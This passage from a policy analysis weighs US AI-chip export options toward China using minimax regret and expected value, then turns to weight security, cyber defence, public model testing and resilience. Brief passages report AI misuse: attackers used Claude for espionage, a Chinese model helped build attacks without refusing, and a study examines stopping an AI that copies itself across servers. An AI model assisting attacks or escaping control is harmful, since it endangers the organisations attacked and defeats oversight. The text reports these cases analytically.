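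A simpler cautious rule is to choose the policy with the highest worst score. Conditional controls are also the best choice under this rule, with a worst score of 5, but the result can depend on things that no chip policy can change. If the first state came with a recession that took ten points off every policy's score, the scores in that column would become −1, −7 and −3, and denial would have the highest worst score. The regrets would not change, because the recession would lower every policy's score equally.

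Savage objected to this simpler rule with the example of a person whose ladder may be defective. Buying a new ladder is a loss of 1, using the old one is a gain of 1 if it is sound, and a fall is a loss of 10. Someone who looked only at the worst outcome would throw the old ladder away no matter how many tests suggested it was sound.

### Adding probabilities

Suppose the first two states are equally likely, and let p be the probability that China is close on its own chips. The expected scores are then:

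- denial: 8 − 6p
- open sales: 3.5 + 2.5p
- conditional controls: 6.5 − 1.5p

If the first two states are equally likely, denial has the highest expected score when p is below one-third, conditional controls when p is between one-third and three-quarters, and open sales when p is above three-quarters. If they are not equally likely, the lower threshold can fall anywhere from 25 to 40 percent and the upper one anywhere from 67 to 80 percent. An official therefore does not need a precise probability, and anyone who puts p between 40 and 67 percent should choose conditional controls whatever they think about the first two states.

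Forecasters expect Huawei to make at most a few percent of Nvidia's compute through 2028, so an official planning only through that year has good reason to put p well below one in three and, with these scores, should choose denial. Someone planning for the 2030s has much less evidence for estimating p, since the optimistic forecast for Huawei's output in 2030 is at least twelve times its expected output in 2028.

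Anderson and Zachary point out that the policy with the highest expected score also has the lowest expected regret, because the best score in each state is the same whichever policy the official picks. So maximizing expected score and minimax regret disagree only because the first is equivalent to minimizing the average regret and the second minimizes the largest. Considering only the largest regret can be a serious mistake when the official knows something about the probabilities. Savage gave the example of an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that American cars would no longer have internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person should toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, though almost anyone would have thought it a bad one.

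*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) offers a middle way, in which people weight regrets by how plausible they find the assumptions behind them. In a simple version for this table, the official might give "as measured" a weight of 1, "far behind" a weight of a half, and the third state a weight of w, which can be small but not zero if the official finds that state barely credible. The largest weighted regret is then 1 for conditional controls, 4w for denial and 3 for open sales, so denial is the best choice under this rule if w is less than a quarter.

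Savage also reinterpreted the rule as a compromise for a group whose members want the same things but disagree about probabilities. If three officials were each certain that a different column was correct, then under conditional controls the one who is sure that China is far behind would think the group had given up 2 points, and the other two would each think it had given up 1. Under denial, two of them would be content, but the third would think the group had given up 4. Conditional controls are easier to accept as a compromise because no official would think the group had given up more than 2 points.

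Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion counts the same whether one member holds it or nine do. Suppose nine officials in ten believed the measured estimate and one believed that China could do without American chips. The rule would still select conditional controls, though denial would have a lower average regret (0.4, compared with 1 for conditional controls). Savage also recognized that members might lie about their beliefs to change the result. An official who wanted to sell chips could gain by claiming to be certain of the third column.

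### Close for a different reason

In the third column, China caught up using its own chips. Suppose instead that it is just as close but depends on American chips smuggled in or rented abroad. Denial would then cut off chips that Chinese developers need, so denial's score might rise from 2 to 8. The other scores can stay the same.

| Invented scores | China far behind | As measured | Close on American chips |
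|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Open sales | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional controls | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Denial is now best in every column, so its regret is always zero and the probabilities no longer affect the choice. Manski notes that almost all decision theorists agree on choosing a policy that does at least as well as every other in every state and better in some. With these scores, an official could be completely wrong about how many months China lags and still choose the best policy.

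The reason China is close therefore matters more than the closeness itself. People often overlook this in public arguments. Those who cite a strong Chinese model as proof that controls have failed are assuming the first table, while those who cite it as a reason to tighten controls are assuming the second.

An official who cannot rule out either cause should put both in the table, which then has four columns. The largest regrets become 4 for denial, 6 for open sales and 3 for conditional controls. Conditional controls still come out best, but by only one point. Savage thought the rule most acceptable when the policy it picks has a much smaller largest regret than the alternatives, which is not the case here.

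The case for denial is clearer by expected value. If the two causes are equally likely, and the first two states are also equally likely, denial has a higher expected score than conditional controls no matter how likely it is that China is close. Open sales score higher than denial only if the probability that China is close exceeds about 82 percent.

### An option that nobody chooses

A well-known defect of minimax regret is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are in the table. Suppose the original table gains a fourth policy, a total technology embargo that every American ally joins. It scores 14 if China is far behind and 0 in the other two columns. The best score in the first column is now 14, so every other policy's regret there goes up by 5.

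| Regret | China far behind | As measured | Close on its own chips | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Open sales | 11 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Conditional controls | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Embargo | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Adding the embargo moves the choice from conditional controls to denial, even though nobody chooses the embargo and nobody has learned anything new about China or either policy. Someone who favoured open sales could likewise make it the choice by adding a policy that scored 0, 0 and 14. The largest regrets would then be 12 for denial, 9 for conditional controls and 8 for open sales.

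The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in the 1950s, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who chooses duck over chicken and ham only because the butcher also has geese. Expected value avoids this defect because adding the embargo does not change the other policies' expected scores. With the first two states equally likely, the embargo's own expected score is 7 − 7p, which is below denial's at every value of p.

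Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that beats all the others in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. They worry about planners who choose among projects from competing firms, since a firm could submit a proposal just to change which of the others wins. A lobbyist or a faction in government could do the same with an extreme policy. They also show that the problem is hard to fix, because any regret-based rule in which adding or changing one option never alters the ranking of two others amounts to choosing by expected value under some set of probabilities.

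Savage replied to Chernoff that nobody claimed the rule found the best policy. He considered it a rule of thumb for people too unsure of their probabilities to use them. He thought a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might reasonably compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. This is a fair defence of the rule as a way to settle disagreements, but a weaker defence of its use by a single official who wants to choose well. Savage later lost confidence in the rule, and in his preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

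The other rules have faults too. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties a good rule should have and noted that none of the commonly used rules had all of them.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) develops a version of the rule that stays consistent as new information arrives. This version keeps a practical safeguard: adding an option that is never the single best in any state does not change which of the others wins. Officials therefore need to scrutinize only the options that are the single best in at least one column. Here they would ask whether the embargo could really score 14 if China were far behind. If it scored 11 or less, it would not have displaced conditional controls.

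### When the policy changes the gap

So far the official's choice has not affected which column turns out to be true. Anderson and Zachary explicitly make the same assumption and call it a useful starting point, but note that some decisions make the outcome that favours them more likely. American policy toward China may instead make the outcome that favours it less likely. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that tightening or loosening export controls can make it harder or easier for China to catch up.

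Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of getting close on its own chips under conditional controls. If the chance is the same under denial, denial has the higher expected score, 6.8 against 6.2. But if denial pushes Beijing to build its chip industry faster and raises the chance to 40 percent, its expected score drops to 5.6 and conditional controls are better. Denial has the higher expected score only if the chance under it stays below 30 percent.

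The remedy in a regret table is to define the states by how China would respond instead of by where it ends up. In one such state, "close only if denied", China gets close on its own chips under denial, and denial scores 2. Under the other two policies China stays where current estimates put it, so open sales score 4 and conditional controls 6. Conditional controls therefore have no regret in this state, and denial has 4. Anthropic's view that Beijing would have built its chip industry under any American policy implies that this state is unlikely, but nobody has yet shown whether that is right.

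The score of 6 for open sales in the third column depends on Chinese companies buying the chips, and in 2026 Beijing kept most of the licensed H200s out. If such restrictions cut the score to 4, conditional controls would beat open sales in every column.

Savage noted that the minimax rule has almost the same mathematics as a two-player game in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. But it would be too pessimistic for the official to treat Beijing as a pure opponent who picks the worst column for the United States, because Beijing cannot simply decide to have good chips, and the two governments share some interests, such as preventing accidents.

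A rival who knows how a policy adjusts to evidence can exploit those adjustments. If Washington promises to relax its controls once Chinese chips are good enough, Beijing gains another reason to improve them or exaggerate how good they are. RAND generally favours strategies that adapt to new information, but it admits that inflexibility can sometimes force concessions from others. It gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

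### What a better estimate is worth

Suppose the three states in the original table are equally likely. Denial and conditional controls then tie for the highest expected score, 6. If the official could learn the true state before choosing, the expected score would be the average of the best scores in the three columns, (9 + 7 + 6) / 3, or about 7.3. Perfect information is therefore worth about 1.3 points, which equals the lowest expected regret the official can achieve without it.

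All of that value comes from learning whether China could do without American chips, which would change the choice of policy. Denial is best in both of the first two columns, so learning whether China was far behind or only several months behind would not change it. With these scores, a government should spend nothing on measuring the lag more precisely and a good deal on finding out what Chinese factories can make.

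Real studies are sometimes wrong, so suppose a study of whether China can manage on its own chips is right 80 percent of the time. If it finds that China cannot, the chance of the third state falls from 33 to 11 percent, and the official chooses denial. If it finds that China can, the chance rises to 67 percent, which is still too low for open sales, so the official chooses conditional controls. The expected score across both cases is 6.6, so the study is worth 0.6 points, less than half the value of perfect information.

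The same study would be worth nothing to an official who starts out thinking that the third state has only a 10 percent chance. A "yes" would raise that to 31 percent, still below one in three, so the official would choose denial whatever the result. Before paying for a study, a government should ask whether any result would change its policy.

Savage described how a test can help even people whose minds it will never change. Peter is certain that 55 percent of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55 percent voted against it. They must place one joint bet on the result, but they may first look at 1,001 random ballots. If they agree beforehand to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, each thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand that they will bet on the wrong side. Supporters of denial and of chip sales could similarly agree, before a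 study of Chinese chip production, which result would lead to which policy.

Unlike the ballots, Chinese companies and officials have reasons to influence a study's result. A study that relied on their statements might be right only 60 percent of the time, which would make it worth 0.2 points instead of 0.6.

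## Which measures hold up if the estimate is wrong

Governments change course, but a table of scores treats a policy as a one-time choice. A mistake they can undo in a month does much less harm than one that lasts for decades. A wrong estimate can also lead a government to adopt a measure that works worse than expected or to reject one that would have worked.

### Chips, machines and rented compute

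The case for a ban on chip sales depends on an estimate of how many good chips Chinese factories will make over the next few years. If American officials underestimate that output, Nvidia loses sales and China loses little. The ban may also speed up Chinese chipmaking. If officials overestimate Chinese output, they may lift a ban that was working. Washington can lift a ban within weeks, but Chinese buyers may not come back, as Beijing showed when it kept out most of the H200s.

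Sales with conditions rely on an estimate of how good Chinese chips are, because the usual aim is to sell something slightly better. If officials overestimate Huawei, the licensed chips give China compute that it could not have made. The roughly 750,000 H200s that the Commerce Department reportedly cleared would have added about a quarter to the compute Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. If officials underestimate Huawei, they offer chips that Chinese companies don't want, which does little harm. Washington can stop issuing licences in a day, but the chips it has already let through will run for years.

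For chipmaking machines, the consequences of the two errors differ much more. The controls rely on an estimate of how soon Chinese toolmakers can build comparable machines. If officials underestimate the toolmakers, the controls cost allied suppliers a lot of business and delay China only briefly. If officials overestimate them, they may decide that the controls are futile and allow the sale of machines that a factory can use for decades. Washington can still approve a blocked sale a year later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also supports the controls because governments can track new chips far more easily while only a few factories make them, a reason that has little to do with who leads in AI.

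Customer checks by cloud companies depend on an estimate of how much compute Chinese developers rent and how much they can do with it. If officials underestimate the developers' efficiency, the threshold in the November rule is too generous. If they overestimate it, data centres in Malaysia and Singapore turn away customers who pose little threat. Even operators without Chinese customers have to keep monitoring. Morrison Foerster points out that the licence requirement also applies when a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. But an operator can cut off a customer, or let it back in, within a day. The threshold may still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

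### Distillation, talks and limits

American developers can block many of the accounts that Chinese companies use to distil their models. How much this slows those companies depends on how much of their progress comes from copying. If officials underestimate what Chinese engineers can do alone, blocking accounts will slow the companies only a little, while honest customers face more identity checks and refusals. If officials overestimate those engineers, they will neglect an inexpensive measure that could have lengthened the American lead. Blocking too much is easier to reverse than blocking too little, because a developer can quickly relax its filters but can't take back answers that others have already collected.

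The case for the incident channel depends very little on estimates of China's AI capacity, since even a weak model can cause an accident. The channel requires some staff and a small loss of secrecy, and either government can stop using it at any time.

A binding limit on training relies on more estimates than any other measure here, because each government has to estimate the other's chip supply and how much of it could stay hidden. An American government that overestimates China may accept a limit that holds back only American developers. One that underestimates China may refuse a limit that would have held back both countries, or sign one that China could exceed with hidden chips. The United States could leave the agreement within months, but its developers would not get back the training they had given up.

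Whether the United States would stay ahead if it paused without China depends on how far Chinese models lag. If they are four to eight months behind and keep up their pace, a six-month pause would leave the United States somewhere between two months behind and two months ahead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag may reach nine months, in which case the same pause would leave a three-month lead.

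Chinese developers might slow down during the pause, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes their strategy as "fast follow", and a follower has less to copy when the leader stops. If they moved at half speed during the pause, they would gain only three months, and the American lead would still be one to five months. So whether America stays ahead depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models as well as on the lag. Officials who overestimate China will refuse a pause that would have kept America ahead, and lose the safety work that developers might have done during it. Officials who underestimate China may approve a pause that lets it overtake America. American developers can resume training at once, but they may need much longer to rebuild a lead.

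| Measure | Main estimate | Cost of overestimating China | Cost of underestimating China | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | Chinese chip output | Officials lift a ban that works | Lost sales, little effect on China | Weeks, but buyers may not return |
| Sales with conditions | Quality of Chinese chips | China gains compute it could not make | Buyers ignore the chips | A day for licences, never for delivered chips |
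| Controls on chipmaking machines | Skill of Chinese toolmakers | Officials let machines go for good | Allied suppliers lose sales for a short delay | Weeks to lift, but sold machines last decades |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Compute rented, and its use | Operators turn away harmless customers | The limit is too generous | Days |
| Curbs on distillation | Share of progress from copying | Officials neglect a cheap measure | Extra checks on honest users for little gain | Days, but collected answers remain |
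| Incident channel | Almost none | Staff time | Staff time | At once |
| Binding limit on training | Both countries' chips | The limit holds back only Americans | Officials refuse a fair limit, or hidden chips break it | Months, without the lost training |
| American pause | Lag, and reliance on American models | Officials refuse a pause they could afford | China overtakes | At once, but the lead may be gone |

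### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run without doing the training. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If a company limited the data leaving the servers that hold the weights to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 100 days, and its security staff would have far longer to notice. A thief who compressed the weights first would need less time. Developers also make many copies on different chips during ordinary training, and each copy needs protection. Nobody can prove that a thief has deleted a stolen model, so adding protection after a theft does little good.

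Theft is only one way to get a comparable model, which limits how much delay protection against theft can add. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each route a rate of success per year and adds the rates together. Suppose a Chinese developer would take eight months on average to match an American model by its own work, a rate of 1.5 a year, and 24 months on average to steal one, a rate of 0.5. With both routes open, the rate is 2 a year and the average wait is six months, so perfect protection would add two months. If the developer could match the model by itself in two months on average, perfect protection would add only about five days.

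Protecting model weights brings less benefit if Chinese developers are closer to catching up than officials think. The only downsides are the expense of security staff and the rules that slow down a company's own researchers. The weights of unreleased models, which Chinese developers have not yet matched, are worth protecting whether or not the estimate is right, and so is anything criminals would want.

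### Repairing software first

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against about thirty organisations, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords. An organisation that fixes these is safer from attacks that use Chinese models, American models or no AI at all.

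When an American developer builds a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, it can give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender finishes its repairs before attackers find a comparable model elsewhere and before the developer releases its own:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders finish and λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, both per year. τ is the length of early access in years. The table uses six months of early access and invented averages for the rest.

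| Attackers' average wait | Repairs take 3 months on average | Repairs take 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 12% |
| 7 months | 66% | 15% |
| 12 months | 73% | 18% |

If attackers need twelve months instead of four, defenders' chances rise by at most 18 percentage points. If defenders repair their systems in three months instead of two years, their chances rise by at least 43 points, whether attackers need four months or twelve. An official who doesn't know which figure is right can therefore do more good by speeding up repairs than by finding out.

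Most of the difficulty is with organisations that have nobody to do the work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call early-access programmes important but insufficient. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get AI-assisted security testing too, and rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond technology companies' products. Some hospital equipment may be so old that its maker no longer issues updates, in which case the hospital has to replace or disconnect it.

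### Testing Chinese models in public

Z.ai published no results on its GLM-5.2 model's hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, but CAISI tested all three. The model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. However, it resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. Anyone deciding whether to use GLM-5.2 can use these results without knowing how far behind China is in AI.

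Testing is already close to routine, since CAISI has published results on at least five Chinese models since September 2025. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Testers have taken much longer. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot announced it, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that its overall hacking score rested on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. CAISI's fuller report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the release. A 72-hour rule would probably produce a thin first report, useful as a start but misleading if no better one followed.

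Public tests cover only what developers release, and they don't restrict anyone. But they cost little and improve the estimates that every other measure relies on.

### Resilience

Resilience is the ability of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Before the alarm about Chinese models, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk try to change what developers build or release, and proposed that society also prepare for the abilities that spread anyway.

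One argument for resilience is that it relies on several defences rather than one. Kapoor and Narayanan think a policy of keeping strong models away from bad actors is brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it. To build resilience against an engineered disease, for example, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in both. These steps work whether an attacker uses a Chinese model, an American one or a textbook.

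Kapoor and Narayanan believe building resilience would burden society far less than enforcing strict controls, but they do not offer a budget. They say governments have done little of it because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with one order. American agencies have not been good at this slower work.

Supporters of denial can fairly reply that none of these measures determines who leads in AI. Updating a hospital's software does not stop a rival navy from using better AI, or a Chinese cloud company from winning customers in Africa. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman of Yale reach a similar view in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe eight possible worlds that differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, how easily others can copy a breakthrough,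 and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence comes, copying is easy and China is racing, they expect Washington's main task to be resilience. If copying is hard instead, the two countries compete to get there first, and preparation alone would do little to make up for losing.

Kapoor and colleagues would answer that organisations change slowly, so a lead in AI turns into power more slowly than the racers expect. This is the main disagreement, and it is about AI in general more than China. Resilience also has limits against the threats it is meant to handle. Barnett cites a RAND study of ways to stop an AI system that copies itself from server to server. The options studied included shutting down the global internet, but Barnett doubts that even steps this extreme would be enough.

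### Rules that change with the evidence

If a measure does depend on the estimate, a government can write the rule to change when the estimate does. The simplest way is to add an expiry date, which forces officials to review the evidence again. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales, for instance, would bind the administration for at least 18 months. But buyers can wait for a ban to lapse, and an expiry date does nothing about machines or chips already exported.

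A limit can also adjust automatically. If Washington always allowed chips 18 months behind Nvidia's newest, roughly where the H200 stands now, the limit would follow American progress and nobody would have to estimate China's. But it would rise whether or not a higher limit made sense. A limit could instead follow China's measured lag, but then the people measuring the lag would in effect set the policy.

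A trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that a particular finding will lead to a particular action. Its advantage is that officials commit before they know which side the evidence will favour. Sullivan and Feldman propose a looser approach, in which officials pick the world they think most likely out of eight and test each policy against it. Officials then ask which policies also work in the other worlds and which the government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one world to another, and the government would have a plan ready for each.

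### A trigger worked through

Suppose Washington announces that it will stop licensing H200s if the best Chinese model's measured lag falls below five months. It measures the lag four times a year, and the true lag stays at seven months.

On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, runs from 142.6 to 147.3, a width of 4.7 points, or about four months of progress. A measured lag could therefore easily be two months off in either direction. With errors of that size, a model that is truly seven months behind would appear to be less than five months behind in 5 percent of tests. The trigger would have a 19 percent chance of going off wrongly in the first year and a 46 percent chance within three years.

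Washington could require two low readings in a row, which would cut the chance of a false alarm over three years to less than 3 percent. But it would then be slow to detect a real change. If the true lag fell to four months, the next two readings would both be under five months only about 63 percent of the time. The estimates would be more precise if the frontier moved faster, since the same error in points would then equal fewer months, or if they drew on a larger set of tests.

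Even with better statistics, we would still need to define "lag." scaling01 describes three ways to measure it, because a Chinese model almost never scores exactly the same as an American one. For example, American models might score 100 in January and 112 in May, and a Chinese model might score 106 in August.

| Method | Point of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next American model below | January | 7 months |
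| Trend line between the two | March | 5 months |
| Next American model above | May | 3 months |

The trigger goes off under one method but not another, and the trend line falls exactly on the threshold. The choice of index matters just as much, since Kimi K3's lag was about three times as long on one index as on another. Washington would have had to choose an index long before Kimi K3's release.

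Companies in both countries would also have reasons to influence the result. A private benchmark like CAISI's PortBench makes it hard for a developer to overstate its models' abilities, but doesn't prevent it from understating them. Chinese companies would lose access to chips if the lag were short, so they could release weakened models, much as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and keep the full versions for themselves. An American company that wanted its Chinese rivals cut off could postpone a release by two months, which might shorten the measured lag by nearly as much.

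Even an accurate estimate of how far Chinese developers have caught up would be a poor basis for a chip ban, because it would not show whether they used American chips or their own. A trigger tied to China's output of high-bandwidth memory would be more relevant, though analysts can only estimate that output.

A lag trigger is better suited to actions that do little harm if it goes off by mistake. It could start an urgent round of software repairs, or require officials to review the H200 licences within a month. Nobody should tie sales of chipmaking machines to an automatic trigger, because the effects of a single false reading would last for decades.

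### What waiting costs

Waiting for better evidence is the careful choice for measures that will still be available later, but Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued in August 2026 that some will not be. He lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI if they decided they had to. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms. Another six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that nobody can track. Only four are reversible, and they are mostly political, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections.

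Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors might be able to find, but once a dangerous model exists, a few chips can run it. He also cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slowest of these rates, and less than one at the fastest.

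That range complicates the case for haste. If progress is sixtyfold a year, a limit on compute would be useless within a few years, however early governments acted, unless they also restricted research. The case for starting soon is strongest if progress is nearer the slow end, where a limit could last for some time. Barnett concedes that nobody can see the points of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early, but for the same reason nobody can say how much harm a year's delay would do.

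Kapoor and Narayanan give an example on the other side. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The early controls were meant as a precaution, but they would have done a great deal of damage if they had stayed in place.

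Barnett's recommendations are milder than his diagnosis. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, make developers report what their models can do, and talk to each other. None of this halts AI development or requires an estimate of the lag. He would also discourage direct sales to small buyers and steer them to cloud services, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. The November rule, by contrast, also restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. If Washington decides to let China have more compute, Barnett's reasoning supports renting it out, because a rental, unlike a sale, can be ended.

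The harm from delay is clearest for a register of chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia alone to ship more compute in 2026 than all American designers had sold in the previous four years. If a register starts a year late, inspectors have to find all of those chips afterwards, relying on owners who may not want to help.
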